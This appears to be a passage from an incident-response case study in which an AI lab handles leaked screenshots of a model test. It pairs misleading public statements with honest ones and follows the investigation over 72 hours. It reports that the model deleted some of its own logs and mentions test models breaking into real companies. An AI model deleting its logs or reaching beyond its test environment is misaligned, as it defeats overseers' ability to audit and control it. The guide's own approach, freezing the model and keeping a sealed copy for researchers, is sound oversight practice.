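| "The screenshots are fake." | Nobody has checked, and she may have the whole transcript | "We are checking the images." |
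| "The model never left its environment." | The team doesn't know this yet | "We have cut the site's outside connections and are reviewing its traffic." |
| "There is no evidence of harm." | This is true even if nobody has looked | "We have checked these systems, and these are still to do." |
| "A rogue employee leaked this." | It accuses someone without proof | "We don't yet know how the images left the site." |
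| "It was only a test." | Models in tests broke into real companies in 2026 | "The model was in a test, and we are checking whether it reached anything real." |

By hour 12 the team has matched the pictures to a run from the previous week. One picture shows a grader's comment that a staff member added two hours after the run ended, so the model could not have captured that screen during the run. Another AI agent might have captured it later, but the viewer's access log shows only human accounts, and the network records contain no unexplained connections. The incident lead now considers the model a very unlikely source. She still keeps it frozen because the safety researcher has confirmed that it deleted some of its logs.

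The access log shows that 22 accounts opened the run, 14 at the laboratory and eight at the contractor. Two of the contractor's staff shared one of those accounts, so 23 people could have taken the pictures. The lawyer interviews them about how they handled the transcript but doesn't search the confidential reporting channel, because the source may have used it first. If somebody did report the deleted logs and got no answer, the laboratory has a second and probably more serious failure to investigate.

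At hour 72 the laboratory still doesn't know who sent the screenshots. It can reopen part of the work anyway, because its criteria for reopening don't require identifying the sender. Laboratory staff get access to other models at the site through individual logins. The contractor's staff stay locked out until the shared account is gone and someone has tested the new accounts. The model that deleted its logs stays frozen, and the laboratory keeps a sealed copy for the researchers investigating why it deleted them.
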